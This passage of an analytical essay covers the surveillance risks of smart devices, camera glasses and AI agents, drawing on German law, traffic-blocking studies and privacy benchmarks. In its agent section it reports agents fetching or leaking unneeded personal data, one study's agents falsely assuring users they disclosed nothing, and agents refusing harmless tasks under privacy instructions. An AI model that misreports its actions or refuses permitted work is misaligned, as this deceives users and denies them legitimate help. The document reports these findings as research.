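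The legislators had assumed that such devices would have no respectable use, but Cayla plainly had one. Schwenke argues that this is no defence. Otherwise, the maker of a pen with a hidden microphone could escape the ban by adding a feature that saves conversations to a notepad app. He thinks the legislators based their assumption on the technology of the 1980s and did not mean to exempt every device with a second function.

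The current version of the law, in the unofficial translation in DATUREX's *§ 8 TDDDG*, covers devices "particularly suitable for and intended for" secret recording. It treats a device as intended for secret recording if the people affected can't clearly recognise that function during normal use. An inspector can therefore establish intent from the design, without separate evidence of what the maker had in mind.

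In November 2017 the regulator applied the ban to children's watches that let parents listen in through an app. It had found that parents were using them to eavesdrop on teachers during lessons (Bundesnetzagentur, 2017). CMS's *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?* notes that the ban covered possession as well as sale. Cayla differs from the watches on Davis's question of "for whom", because its recordings went to the company and parents could not play them back.

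Camera glasses have been harder. Bundesnetzagentur (2023) stated that smart glasses were not allowed without a light or sound signal, and Bundesnetzagentur (2024) added that people must be able to recognise "clearly and easily" that someone is recording them. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a small light, but Koever (2026) writes in *Kann man Überwachungsbrillen verbieten?* that they otherwise look almost the same as ordinary glasses. Carey (2026) reports in *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* that Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said his office had tested the light and found it too faint to see reliably in normal daylight.

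The regulator disagreed and saw no basis for a ban because the light made recording recognisable, as *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reported in August. *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche* (Nicolaus, 2026) describes how members of the federal parliament criticised that decision in September. HateAid, a group that campaigns against digital violence, has also filed a criminal complaint against the managers of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban and Oakley, and against four retailers (Notebookcheck). The two sides disagree about whether people can see the light, which is much easier to investigate than Meta's intentions.

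German law is strict about disguised devices but doesn't deal with combinations of functions. The hypothetical home camera would probably be allowed, because it hangs on a wall and looks like a camera. But Anna can see every camera on her street and still not know that a neighbour can search them all for her face.

### Would every phone fail?

A phone contains cameras, microphones and a location sensor, and its owner can record a conversation while it is in a pocket. If the possibility of secret surveillance were enough to ban a product, almost nobody could legally own a phone. Schwenke makes the same point about German law, under which practically all smart devices would count as bugging devices if potential misuse were sufficient.

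The objection defeats any rule that a product must have no dangerous affordances, but it is less effective against a rule that weighs them. McGrenere and Ho criticise Gibson for implying that a stair is either climbable or not, when some stairs are climbable only with great difficulty. They cite the psychologist William Warren, who divided the height of a step by the length of the climber's leg. Climbing takes the least energy at one ratio, and above a higher ratio a person can't climb on two legs at all. Surveillance has no such formula, but a reviewer can still ask who can use an affordance, how much effort it takes, and whether the people affected would notice.

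In interpreting the German ban, Schwenke already considers how hard it is to misuse a product. He would not blame the maker because a user could tape over a recording light, since the user has to alter the device. Nor would he count an attack that needs programming skills. He would count a maker-supplied switch that turns the light off, or a fault that an average user could exploit without effort. The setting in Cayla's app was therefore enough to make the doll illegal. He thought the pendant was inadequate even when it worked, because clothes could cover it and children expect toys to blink.

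Schwenke is less convincing on visibility. He accepts the usual reason for exempting phones, that everyone knows they can record. But people can know this without knowing that a particular phone is recording. If familiarity were enough, camera glasses would become easier to justify as Meta sold more of them, even though bystanders still couldn't tell which pairs had cameras. A better reason for leniency is that people usually have to hold up a phone to film with it, though they can record sound without doing so.

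Weighing benefits against harms therefore gives different results for different functions of the same phone. The camera does fairly well because filming is usually visible. Secret sound recording does badly because any owner can do it for free without being noticed. Banning phones would still do far more harm than good, so a government can punish secret recording instead, as Germany does. The maker is a separate case because it can change millions of phones with one update. Checks on updates would address that power without taking phones from their owners.

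If we ask the same questions about the invented street, the search function is the main concern. Any neighbour in the scheme can use it within seconds, and Anna gets no sign when one does. Without it, the motion alerts and face labels would be much less worrying.

Manufacturers can fairly object that they can't foresee everything people will do with a product. Schwenke responds by separating the ban from the punishment. If a serious flaw is discovered after the sale, the product becomes illegal, but the maker can be punished only after it knew or should have known about the flaw.

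Reviewers must also weigh what a product does for people, since Gibson's affordances include benefits as well as harms. Salha-Galvan and Xu likewise want audits to assess privacy together with usefulness, because an assistant with no access to personal data would be perfectly private but not very helpful. The same camera in a pair of glasses lets a blind person read a letter and lets someone else film strangers on a train. Reviewers could agree on who can do what, how easily and how visibly, and still disagree about whether the glasses should be sold.

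## How much of the data does the service need?

Glasses that read a letter aloud have to photograph it. Researchers can partly test whether a product also has to send such data to its maker.

Excess collection is the data a product collects beyond what its functions require. A flashlight app needs no data about its user, so all the user data that Brightest Flashlight sent to advertising networks was excess. Excess is harder to measure when a product does many things, because each new function can add to the data the product requires.

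*Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 64 functions of smart-home assistants, from setting an alarm to feeding a pet, drawn from earlier research and product documents. It matches these functions with 34 kinds of data, giving 183 pairs of a function and a kind of data. User preferences are matched with 35 of the functions, and location data and account data with 15 each.

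Suppose a company sells a speaker that collects eight of these kinds of data: history, preferences, schedule, location, account information, payment information, contacts and the content of messages. The data for each function comes from the list.

| Functions on offer | What the newest function adds | Kinds required | Kinds in excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | History, preferences, schedule | 3 | 5 |
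| Alarm, weather | Location | 4 | 4 |
| Alarm, weather, shopping | Account and payment information | 6 | 2 |
| Alarm, weather, shopping, messages | Contacts, content of messages | 8 | 0 |

The speaker collects the same eight kinds of data in every row. The company has eliminated the excess by adding features that need the data, while still collecting all of it.

A product's excess data is whatever it collects that none of its functions require. Adding a function can shrink the excess or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it unless the product starts collecting more. One way to keep unused functions from reducing the excess is to count only the functions a person uses. Someone who uses the speaker only as an alarm clock still gives up five kinds of data that the alarm doesn't need, however many other functions the speaker has.

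The list is based on documents describing what assistants collect for each function, which may be more than the function needs. An alarm clock, for example, can ring on time without a history of earlier alarms. To find out what a function needs, someone has to remove data and test whether the function still works.

### Cutting off one destination at a time

In *Blocking without Breaking*, Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021) connected 31 household devices, including cameras, plugs, smart speakers, televisions and a rice cooker, to a router they controlled. They listed every destination (an internet server or group of servers) that each device contacted.

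A script then switched a device on, waited two minutes for it to start, triggered its main function and checked the result. For a speaker, a synthetic voice asked "What is the capital of Italy?" and the script looked for the burst of traffic that accompanies an answer. For most other devices, it compared a screenshot of the companion phone app with one from a successful run.

Next, the researchers blocked one destination and repeated the test at least ten times, because some devices occasionally fail for unrelated reasons. If the function worked in at least 80% of the runs, they classed the destination as non-required and left it blocked. If it failed in at least 80%, they classed the destination as required and unblocked it. If neither happened, they kept testing until one did. Then they moved on to the next destination.

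The devices contacted 119 destinations, 62 of which were not required. Sixteen devices contacted those 62, while the other 15 contacted only servers they needed.

| Device | Function tested | Required destinations | Non-required destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo Dot | Answer a question | 3 | 7 |
| Google Home | Answer a question | 4 | 5 |
| Amazon Fire TV | Play a YouTube video | 3 | 11 |
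| Roku TV | Play a YouTube video | 2 | 8 |
| TP-Link plug | Switch on and off | 1 | 3 |

No device needed any of the third parties it contacted, such as advertising companies. The researchers then blocked all the non-required destinations for a week and tested each device once a day, and all 217 tests succeeded. Ordinary ad-blocking lists would have blocked far fewer destinations, since the best of the four the researchers checked included only six of the 62.

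During successful tests, the devices sent an average of only 1,931 bytes in total to servers they didn't need, about as many characters as fit on a typed page. This doesn't mean that seven-tenths of what an Echo Dot sends is surplus. The messages were too small to contain hours of recordings, but even a short message can reveal that a device is on and what it is doing.

Some non-required connections also have a legitimate purpose. A Samsung hub contacted one of the 62 destinations with "fw-update" in its name, so blocking it might well stop security updates. Both television devices contacted Netflix when nobody was watching it, which the researchers attribute to previews on the menu screen. The names of other destinations suggest logs and diagnostics. Nobody outside the companies can be sure what these connections are for, because the traffic was encrypted and the researchers could see where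 it went but not what it contained.

The team also tried at least three more functions on each device, which lets us compare the invented speaker with real devices. Only five devices needed to contact a new destination for any of these functions. The Echo Dot, for example, needed one to stream music from Amazon. When asked to play music from YouTube, the Google Home contacted four more servers that it didn't need, two of them for advertising. The extra functions therefore did little to justify the extra connections, at least on these devices in 2020.

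Blocking tests are less informative about the connections a device does need. An Echo Dot sends its owner's voice to a required server, but a blocking test can't show whether Amazon has to keep the recording after responding. Makers also decide what their devices depend on. Some Echo models used to process speech on the device, so uploading the audio is a design choice, but a blocking test would classify the upload as required on any device without that option. Some websites don't load for people who use tracking blockers, and a maker could even program a device to stop working whenever it can't reach an advertiser's server, which the test would then classify as required too.

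More recent work has made the blocking easier without removing these limits. *Blocking without Breaking* needed a new script for each function of each device, and its list would go out of date if a maker switched servers. *Intelligent Detection of Non-Essential IoT Traffic on the Home Gateway* (2025) describes software that learned from the traffic of eight devices to recognise non-essential destinations, including ones not in its training data. A home router could use the software to block these destinations as they appear.

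### What AI browser assistants send

How a company uses data can also reveal excess collection. In a 2022 audit of Alexa, Iqbal and colleagues gave test accounts different interests and compared the advertising each attracted. Alexa can answer a question about cars without advertisers bidding more to reach the person who asked, so the ad targeting was a secondary use of the data even if Alexa needed the recording to answer.

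Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, could see more because they studied software on their own computer. They tested ten popular browser extensions that use AI to summarise web pages and answer questions about them, and read the outgoing traffic by decrypting it with a program on the computer. They visited ten public websites, such as a news site and a shop, and ten that show private information, such as a health portal and a bank. On each site they asked every assistant for a summary and then asked a follow-up question, for a total of 200 tests.

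When Vekaria and colleagues asked for summaries of pages containing medical records, students' grades or private emails, several assistants sent that data to their makers' servers. The researchers consider this a serious failure of privacy, and some users would certainly be surprised by it. But an assistant that works on a remote server can't summarise text it doesn't have, so much of this data was necessary for the function and doesn't meet the definition of excess collection.

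Some extensions also sent data that is harder to justify. Merlin, which had about a million installations, sent what people typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax agency's refund page. It also sent users' questions to Google Analytics. Harpa and an extension called Copilot sent the user's whole chat history with every new question. Harpa and MaxAI sent the address of the page to Mixpanel, an analytics company. Harpa stated on its Chrome store page that it did not collect or sell user data.

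The extensions didn't track scrolling or clicks when nobody was using them, although Sider and Copilot responded to Google searches automatically.

Comparing the products shows what the service needs better than any maker's explanation does. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and the company's server fetched the page. That was enough to summarise a public article, but the server wasn't logged in as the user, so it couldn't fetch or summarise a medical record. Other assistants sent the page's full text from the user's browser. This was often unnecessary for public pages, but it made summaries of private pages possible. A person could reasonably want that for a bank statement and refuse it for a medical record. Wiseone asked for consent on each new website, so users could make that choice site by site.

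*SPILLage* (2026) describes a test of three agents that browse the web for their users: Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Brave's AI Browsing. Each received the same ten shopping requests, with personal details added. Atlas and Brave finished the tasks using only the relevant details, but Comet also disclosed details that had nothing to do with the shopping. Ten requests are too few to reliably estimate how often an agent discloses irrelevant details, but they show that the shopping didn't require those disclosures.

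### Counting permissions on AI glasses

AI glasses connect to a companion app on the owner's phone, and Android apps must declare the permissions they may use to access the phone's functions and data. In October 2026, the security publication Cybernews counted the permissions requested by seven brands' apps, using data from the privacy auditors Exodus Privacy. According to Tech Times UK's *Smart Glasses Could Be Watching You Back* (2026), Meta's app requested the most, with 70, followed by Even Realities with 61, Solos with 55 and Rokid with 53. Halliday's requested the fewest, with 32.

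Android classes 18 of the Meta app's permissions as "dangerous", including some for recording audio and handling text messages. The label means the permission can give access to sensitive data or functions, so the owner has to approve it. It doesn't mean the app is malicious or has ever used the permission. Glasses that read messages aloud need access to those messages. Finding out whether an app's code uses a permission, and for what, takes a different kind of examination.

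The rankings also depend on the measure. Halliday's app requested fewer than half as many permissions as Meta's, but a larger share of them were dangerous (38% against 26%). The apps from INMO and Solos contained six trackers each, while Meta's contained one, which Cybernews identified as internal debugging software. Meta's low count is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, since a company has little reason to put other companies' trackers in its own app. Three of the six trackers in the Solos app were Meta's.

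Cybernews also found that none of the seven brands ran voice, translation or image analysis entirely on the glasses. Every maker sends data to the cloud, most likely because a light pair of glasses has little room for a processor and battery. A rule against uploading would probably ban the product as it now exists.

Even Realities states that it deletes voice captures immediately. If it does, a company can answer a spoken question without keeping the recording. Five of the seven makers don't clearly specify how long they keep any data. Meta keeps some data for between 30 days and a year. It might want recordings to improve its software, but that is a separate purpose from answering the question.

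### Whether AI agents take only what a task requires

Permissions are even less useful for judging whether an AI agent collects too much data, because the agent may need almost any of its user's data at some point. An evaluator therefore has to measure, for each task, how much data the agent collects beyond what that task needs.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 246 tasks using working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and a code-sharing site. The agent received a document, such as an email thread, that contained the facts it needed and some sensitive ones it didn't. In one task, it had to approve a code change and leave a short comment. The conversation it was given mentioned that a colleague, Rachel, would soon be absent, and the agent included this in the comment.

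| Model running the agent | Tasks with a leak | Tasks with a leak after privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% |

The instructions said that the document might contain details the agent should not use, and included worked examples. They helped every model, but GPT-4o's completion rate fell slightly, from 46% to 42%, and agents sometimes refused harmless tasks. Leaks were most common when an agent had to write at length. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

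A model's answers about privacy are a poor guide to how well it protects data during a task. When researchers asked GPT-4o mini whether it should share a detail, it gave the private answer 89% of the time, but it avoided leaks in only 54% of tasks. Llama 3.3 gave the private answer 82% of the time and avoided leaks in 88% of tasks. The paper reports a larger gap between answers and behaviour for every model, but the behaviour figures in that comparison are identical to the agents' task-completion scores.

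*AgentDAM* tested what agents did with data they already had. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined the earlier step, when an agent decides what to fetch. The researchers wrote 1,182 cases and set the minimum data for each in advance by checking whether the agent could complete the task correctly without a given item. One task required two blood-test results. The agent could request only those two fields or the patient's entire record, which included a national identity number and a home address.

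All ten agents sometimes fetched more data than they needed, from 7% of cases for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks generally took more unnecessary data, but GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 (both about 86%) and took unnecessary data in only 21% of cases. A privacy instruction reduced GPT-5.1's rate to 12% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48% to 36%.

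These results also make excess collection weaker evidence of a hidden motive. Nobody stood to profit when an agent in *PrivacyPeek* fetched a home address. The agent requested the whole record because that was an easy way to get two numbers, and a company's programmers may do the same.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Accessed, never disclosed*, a November 2026 study, gave medical agents clinical reasoning questions that they could answer without knowing who the patient was. Three of the five models looked up identifying information even under the study's strictest privacy boundary. GPT-5.5 did so only under the two loosest boundaries, and Claude Opus 4.8 never did, though the researchers ran it only once.

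However, under one of the boundaries, Claude Opus 4.8 also skipped 15% of the lookups that other tasks required. A medical agent that fails to look up the right patient is of little use, so *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) scores privacy and task completion together.

A user usually can't detect unnecessary access by reading the agent's answer. A good answer to a clinical question would leave out a home address even if the agent had fetched one. The answer can also be false. *AgentTell* (2026) describes sessions in which agents learned something private on one website and then revealed it through their choices on another, although neutral options were available. In one example, agents revealed an affiliation in 90% of sessions after the user had asked them to withhold it. In about a third of all leaking sessions, the agent's final message assured the user that it had disclosed no personal information.

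Controls outside the model look more promising than instructions to it. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, a gate allowed each lookup only if the task required it, which almost eliminated unnecessary access in the one model tested. But someone has to decide what each task requires, and that decision is often debatable.

Salha-Galvan and Xu give the example of an assistant that reads a user's medical information before recommending a restaurant, in case of allergies. The test in *PrivacyPeek* excludes anything that merely adds context, so the lookup is excessive if the user only asked for somewhere to eat nearby. Someone with a severe nut allergy might be grateful for it, while someone else would be alarmed that the assistant had read their medical file when they asked for pizza. A company that describes the function as "recommendations that suit your life", rather than "finding a restaurant",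 can claim to need nearly everything instead of just a location.

Zhang, Han and colleagues suggest that the person responsible for a workflow, rather than the agent, should set its limits together with a privacy reviewer or another expert. This can work in a hospital. But the party responsible for a kitchen speaker is its maker, which usually has no outside reviewer and benefits from describing the function broadly enough to justify collecting more data.

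## Do people know what a product can sense?

A buyer can choose not to buy a speaker whose functions the company has defined too broadly, but only if the buyer knows what the speaker collects. That is hard to know, partly because designers have spent more than thirty years trying to build computers that people don't notice.

### Computers that disappear

Mark Weiser, who worked at PARC, Xerox's research laboratory in California, wanted to replace the personal computer with hundreds of small connected ones in every room. He called this ubiquitous computing in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), where he wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear." He compared such technologies to the electric motors in a car. A typical car had 22, but a driver who switches on the wipers has no reason to think about which motor is running.

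One of his examples was the Active Badge, a clip-on device about the size of a staff card, developed at the Olivetti research laboratory in Cambridge. It sent an infrared code about every 15 seconds to receivers around the building. These signals showed which room each person was in, so the system could forward phone calls to them. At PARC, doors opened only for the right badge and appointment diaries were filled in automatically. Forwarding a call requires only a person's current location, but the diary needs a record of where people have been, which a manager could also use to see who takes long lunches.

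Weiser warned that a single rogue device could record everything in a room, and that employers, officials and marketing firms could misuse data from the badges. His main answer was encryption, which keeps strangers from reading the data but does little to stop misuse by the organisation that holds it. He also liked a rule from Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University that computers should give people the same privacy safeguards as the physical world. A burglar can get through a locked door but leaves a broken lock behind. By that standard, anyone who listens through a hidden microphone should leave evidence that the people in the room can find.

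### Feedback, control and notice

*Design for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (Bellotti and Sellen, 1993) describes EuroPARC, Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, which had put a camera, monitor, microphone and speakers in every office so that staff could see and talk to each other from their desks. Bellotti and Sellen, who did their research there, wanted such systems to give people feedback about when information about them is being collected and who receives it, and control over what they give out and to whom.

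At EuroPARC, colleagues could "glance" at each other through a few seconds of silent video, and a sound marked the start and end. Longer video connections caused more trouble because people could easily forget their own camera was still on after the other person switched theirs off. Visitors were worse off because the monitor beside each public camera showed its picture but not who else was watching.

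Bellotti and Sellen divided feedback and control into four matters, which also suit a guest at dinner near a smart speaker.

| Matter | What feedback would tell the guest | What control would let the guest do |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | When the speaker uploads their voice | Keep their voice out of the upload |
| Construction | Whether the company transcribes and stores it | Have the recording deleted |
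| Accessibility | That the host, and perhaps the company's staff, can hear it | Decide who hears it |
| Purpose | Whether it helps to train a model or choose advertisements | Object to a use |

They accepted that nobody could technically control what the data was used for, and hoped that people who learned of a misuse would object. That was reasonable at EuroPARC, where the staff mostly trusted one another and could refuse connections. It is less reasonable to expect this of a dinner guest in a home with an Amazon device, who will probably never meet anyone from the company.

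In *Privacy by Design*, Langheinrich (2001) added requirements from privacy law, including notice and consent. His example was a coffee cup that remembers conversations. Its owner accidentally leaves it in a colleague's office and learns that evening that the colleague spent most of the day gossiping about her. Langheinrich wanted devices to announce what they collect in a standard format that a visitor's own device could read. One announcement could cover all the sensors in a building. It could even list sound recording in every room when few rooms had microphones, which would be legal but would tell a visitor very little.

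Langheinrich also saw that notice does little for someone who can't refuse. He wrote that getting people's consent "comes dangerously close to blackmailing" if they have to accept recording to enter a public building. He preferred designs that offered a real alternative, such as a meeting recorder that mutes anyone who hasn't agreed. Where asking everyone was impractical, he suggested that a device should record only while its owner was present, which would have protected the gossiping colleague.

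In 2003 Richard Beckwith, a researcher at Intel, published a study of a care home where residents wore badges that tracked their location and sensors under their beds measured weight. Beckwith talked to residents, relatives and staff, and found that they had a limited understanding of what the system recorded and saw little danger in it. This matters because a bed sensor that helps nurses notice weight loss can also show when someone gets up at night, or that two people are in the bed. Residents could not tell from the bed or the badge what someone could work out from the data.

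### The microphone in Nest Secure

Even buyers who carefully read the original Google Store listing for Google's Nest Secure alarm would not have learned that it had a microphone. The listing mentioned only motion, proximity and tamper detection, according to 9to5Google. The Daily Herald's *Google forgot to notify customers it put microphones in Nest security systems* reports that the alarm had been on sale for 18 months when Google revealed the microphone in 2019 by offering to turn the alarm into "an always-listening Assistant speaker".

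Three US senators wrote to Google's chief executive to ask when the company had become aware of the problem and whether any third party had used the microphone for an unauthorised purpose (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Leaders Seek Answers on Google Nest Undisclosed Microphones*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC to seek to separate Nest from Google and to make Google give up any data it had wrongfully obtained (Fortune, 2019). Google said the microphone had never been on, in which case it would have had no recordings to give up.

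The kind of feedback Bellotti and Sellen wanted would not have revealed a microphone that was off, because a light or sound only indicates when a device is recording. Owners needed an accurate list of the device's parts, including any not yet in use.

### What owners and users believe

About a third of American adults have a smart speaker, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), so mistaken beliefs about these devices affect many homes. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when they learn more about device traffic. The researchers gave 35 people software that displayed the traffic from their own household devices, including where the data went and how often. Another 132 saw simulated reports with different amounts of advertising traffic.

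In both groups, people whose devices proved as trustworthy as they had expected were more satisfied and more inclined to keep using them. In the online experiment, the people most concerned about data collection were the most willing to block connections. Information therefore seems to affect what people want to do. However, the study measured intentions rather than behavior, and the 35 people who had signed up for monitoring software may have been unusually curious about their devices.

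People can underestimate what a product collects and overestimate how long it keeps the data. Khatun and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Al-Ameen and colleagues in which about 30% of users thought their device did not collect personal details such as their name and date of birth, when it did. But 58% thought it kept their data forever, when the data disappeared after a while.

Users of chatbots make similar mistakes. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of chatbots that take part in group chats on Discord, Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack. Many participants underestimated what these bots could see, especially deleted messages and metadata (such as who sent a message and when). Even people who understood the bots' access well usually kept using them because they were useful. A defender of the fair-price view could reasonably cite this result, since some people do know what they are giving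 up and accept it.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 people. About 64% had privacy concerns about their conversations with ChatGPT, and participants generally did not believe that their chats would stay private. But a person can suspect that OpenAI keeps their chats without knowing that giving a chat a thumbs-down might let the company train on it.

Young people in the focus groups of *Convenience vs. Control* (2026) worried that voice assistants were always listening, and didn't know where their recordings went. Some noticed related advertisements after talking to an assistant and concluded that companies were sharing their conversations. They may have been partly right, because the 2022 audit of Alexa found that Amazon used people's requests to target advertising. But getting an advertisement for snorkels after asking Alexa about snorkelling isn't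 evidence that Alexa also listened to a conversation at dinner.

*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers through a browser extension that played them random recordings from their own accounts. Almost half hadn't known the company was keeping recordings permanently. Only a quarter said they had ever reviewed any, and very few had deleted one. They considered permanent storage unacceptable for more than half of the recordings they heard.

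Amazon has since added automatic deletion, so the storage practices in that study are out of date, but its data on who was recorded are still informative. Other members of the household were the main speakers in 32% of the recordings, and guests were in 4%. At that rate, the median account, which had 1,850 recordings, would include about 80 with a guest as the main speaker.

Malkin and colleagues surveyed only the people who controlled the speakers, and the rest of the household probably knew less. *Privacy by Voice* (2026), a study of young Canadians, points out that people often don't control the settings of a shared device. A teenager who learns that the kitchen speaker keeps recordings may still have to persuade a parent to delete them.

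The consequences can be serious even if the maker doesn't misuse the data. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025) describes the 2017 attack on CloudPets, a maker of internet-connected soft toys. The attack exposed about two million voice messages between children and their parents. A parent who thought the messages stayed inside the toy would have had no reason to worry about the company's security.

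### Who watches the footage from Meta's glasses

In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that people in Kenya were watching footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. They worked for Sama, a company that labelled data for Meta's AI. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) reports that workers described seeing financial information and people changing clothes, using the bathroom and engaging in intimate activity. Interviews like these are good evidence that reviewers saw such scenes, but they can't establish how common they were.

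On 4 March two customers, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu, sued Meta and its partner Luxottica of America in a federal court in California. They allege that slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" misled buyers, because the companies did not make it clear enough that footage could go to Meta's servers and that people might watch it. *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's account of the case, describes an alleged incident in which a man put his glasses on a bedside table and left the room, and his partner then came in and changed clothes, unaware that the glasses were recording. The footage allegedly went to workers in Kenya. If this happened, following Langheinrich's old suggestion of recording only in the owner's presence would have prevented it.

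On 31 August the plaintiffs widened the suit to include people who appeared in the recordings but had never bought or worn the glasses. The plaintiffs argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed hasn't agreed to let Meta collect the footage or strangers overseas inspect it. They also allege that Meta's method of hiding faces doesn't work and that workers lost their jobs after raising concerns, according to MLex's *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses, amended claims filed* (2026). The court has not decided whether any of these allegations are true.

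Meta disputes the claims and told Fortune it would fight the case. It says photos and videos stay on the user's device unless the user chooses to share them with Meta or someone else. When people use Meta AI, the company may review their data to improve its products, which it says many other companies also do. It takes steps to filter out identifying information. Sama told Meta it was not aware of any work in which people reviewed sexual content or faces consistently remained unblurred.

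The two sides agree that people may look at some of what users share with Meta AI. They disagree about what the footage includes, how well the filters work and what buyers understood. Barnes & Thornburg expects Meta to rely on its terms of service and privacy policies, and notes that many people who hear "AI" assume that only software will process their data. That assumption is understandable, but people also review some Alexa requests.

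Better wording could help buyers, but it would not have helped the woman in the bedroom, who had no reason to read the terms for someone else's glasses.

### Whether bystanders notice the light

In January 2026 the BBC found that dozens of male influencers had used Meta's glasses to secretly film women for TikTok and Instagram. One of the women, Dilara, was 21 and on her lunch break when a man started talking to her. The video, which included her phone number, got 1.3 million views, and she received a flood of calls and messages. None of the women who spoke to the BBC had noticed the glasses' recording light. The BBC also found online videos that explained how to cover or disable it.

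These cases show that people can miss the light, but not how often they do. A woman who noticed it might have walked away, leaving no video for the BBC to find.

In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger group in China about such lights. They questioned 293 people as potential bystanders and 232 as wearers, though most of the second group had never used camera glasses. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers considered the lights sufficient.

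| Problem with the light | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Meaningless to people who don't know the glasses | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Easy to cover deliberately | 41.3% | 30.6% |

Everyone surveyed had seen photographs of the light and read an explanation of its signals before answering. A stranger on a bus gets no such introduction, so the survey may overstate how well the light works. But it measured opinions, and people can be wrong about what they would notice. Direct evidence is hard to find. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a two-week diary study of people who wore camera glasses, and notes that the study collected the wearers' accounts of bystanders without measuring how often bystanders detected the recording. A regulator that wants to know whether the light works,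 as Germany's does, could have someone walk through a crowd with the light on and then ask people what they saw.

Sound was the most popular addition in the survey, with support from 72% of bystanders and 59% of wearers. People facing the other way would hear it, but a device that beeps in a hospital waiting room or during a conversation is annoying, and wearers might look for a way to silence it. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites a study in which participants strongly preferred a physical shutter that covers the lens. Anyone can see when a shutter is blocking the camera, whereas a dark recording light could mean that the camera is off or that someone has put tape over the light.

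### Why notice leaves bystanders without a choice

Labels can help people before they buy. Khatun and colleagues describe proposals for privacy labels, modelled on food nutrition labels, that list a device's sensors, what the data is for and whether the maker shares it. Such a label on Nest Secure might have warned buyers about the microphone. But makers would presumably supply the information, and a company that forgets to list a microphone in its specifications could forget to list it on the label too. Labels on the box also don't help visitors to the house, who never see it.

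A visitor can see a recording light, but it shows only that the camera is capturing something, which is the first row of Bellotti and Sellen's framework. It doesn't show whether the footage will leave the glasses, whether a contractor will watch it or whether software will try to recognise the faces in it. Someone who might accept appearing in a friend's holiday video could reasonably object to any of these.

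By the time a bystander sees the light, the camera may already have filmed them. Depending on the situation, between 52% and 80% of the bystanders in Wang and colleagues' survey said they would try to avoid the camera, and between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop. Avoiding the camera on a bus may mean getting off, and asking only works if the wearer agrees. Bystanders also wanted wearers to get consent beforehand more than wearers were willing to. For filming among strangers in a gym, the gap was 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers call the overall gap a "persistent chasm", which seems too strong for less than one point, but even wearers who are willing to get consent can't ask everyone in a gym.

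Researchers have tried to give bystanders a way to refuse recording automatically. In some designs, a person wears a marker or makes a gesture, and smart glasses stop recording or hide the person's face. In others, the person's phone broadcasts their preference. Wang and colleagues had ten pairs of people, each made up of a designer or researcher and an experienced smart-glasses user, assess twelve protective technologies. They concluded that technologies that let bystanders refuse also make bystanders responsible for protecting themselves. A person has to expect a camera before leaving home, and glasses from a maker that hasn't adopted the system may not respond to the signal. Such a system also treats anyone who hasn't heard of it as having agreed to be recorded.

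Building owners can impose rules that individual visitors can't. BNN Bloomberg's *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reports that several British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, have restricted the use of Meta's glasses. If staff enforce the rule, customers don't have to spot a recording light or confront a stranger. But a blind customer who uses the glasses to read the menu will lose that help unless the pub makes an exception.

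## Do products gain surveillance functions after sale?

Software updates can add surveillance functions to products after sale, so a pub that lets customers wear camera glasses can't know what the glasses will do after their next update. Amazon turned Echo speakers into motion detectors by changing their software. Detecting that somebody is in a room is less intrusive than recognising who it is, but in 2025 and 2026 two companies moved closer to recognising people. Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, linked its customers' cameras into a search network for lost dogs and introduced face recognition. Meta put face-recognition code into the phone app for its glasses.

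People arguing about these cases often confuse what a product can do, what its maker intends and what anyone has done with it. Code on a phone is evidence of capability, and an internal email may be evidence of intention, but neither shows that anyone has used the product to watch people.

### Ring's search for lost dogs

Ring sells doorbells and other cameras that record when they detect motion. In October 2025 it launched Search Party, a feature for finding lost dogs. The dog's owner posts a photo in Ring's app, and software checks footage from participating outdoor cameras nearby for a similar dog. If it finds one, Ring alerts the camera's owner, who can share the clip or ignore the alert.

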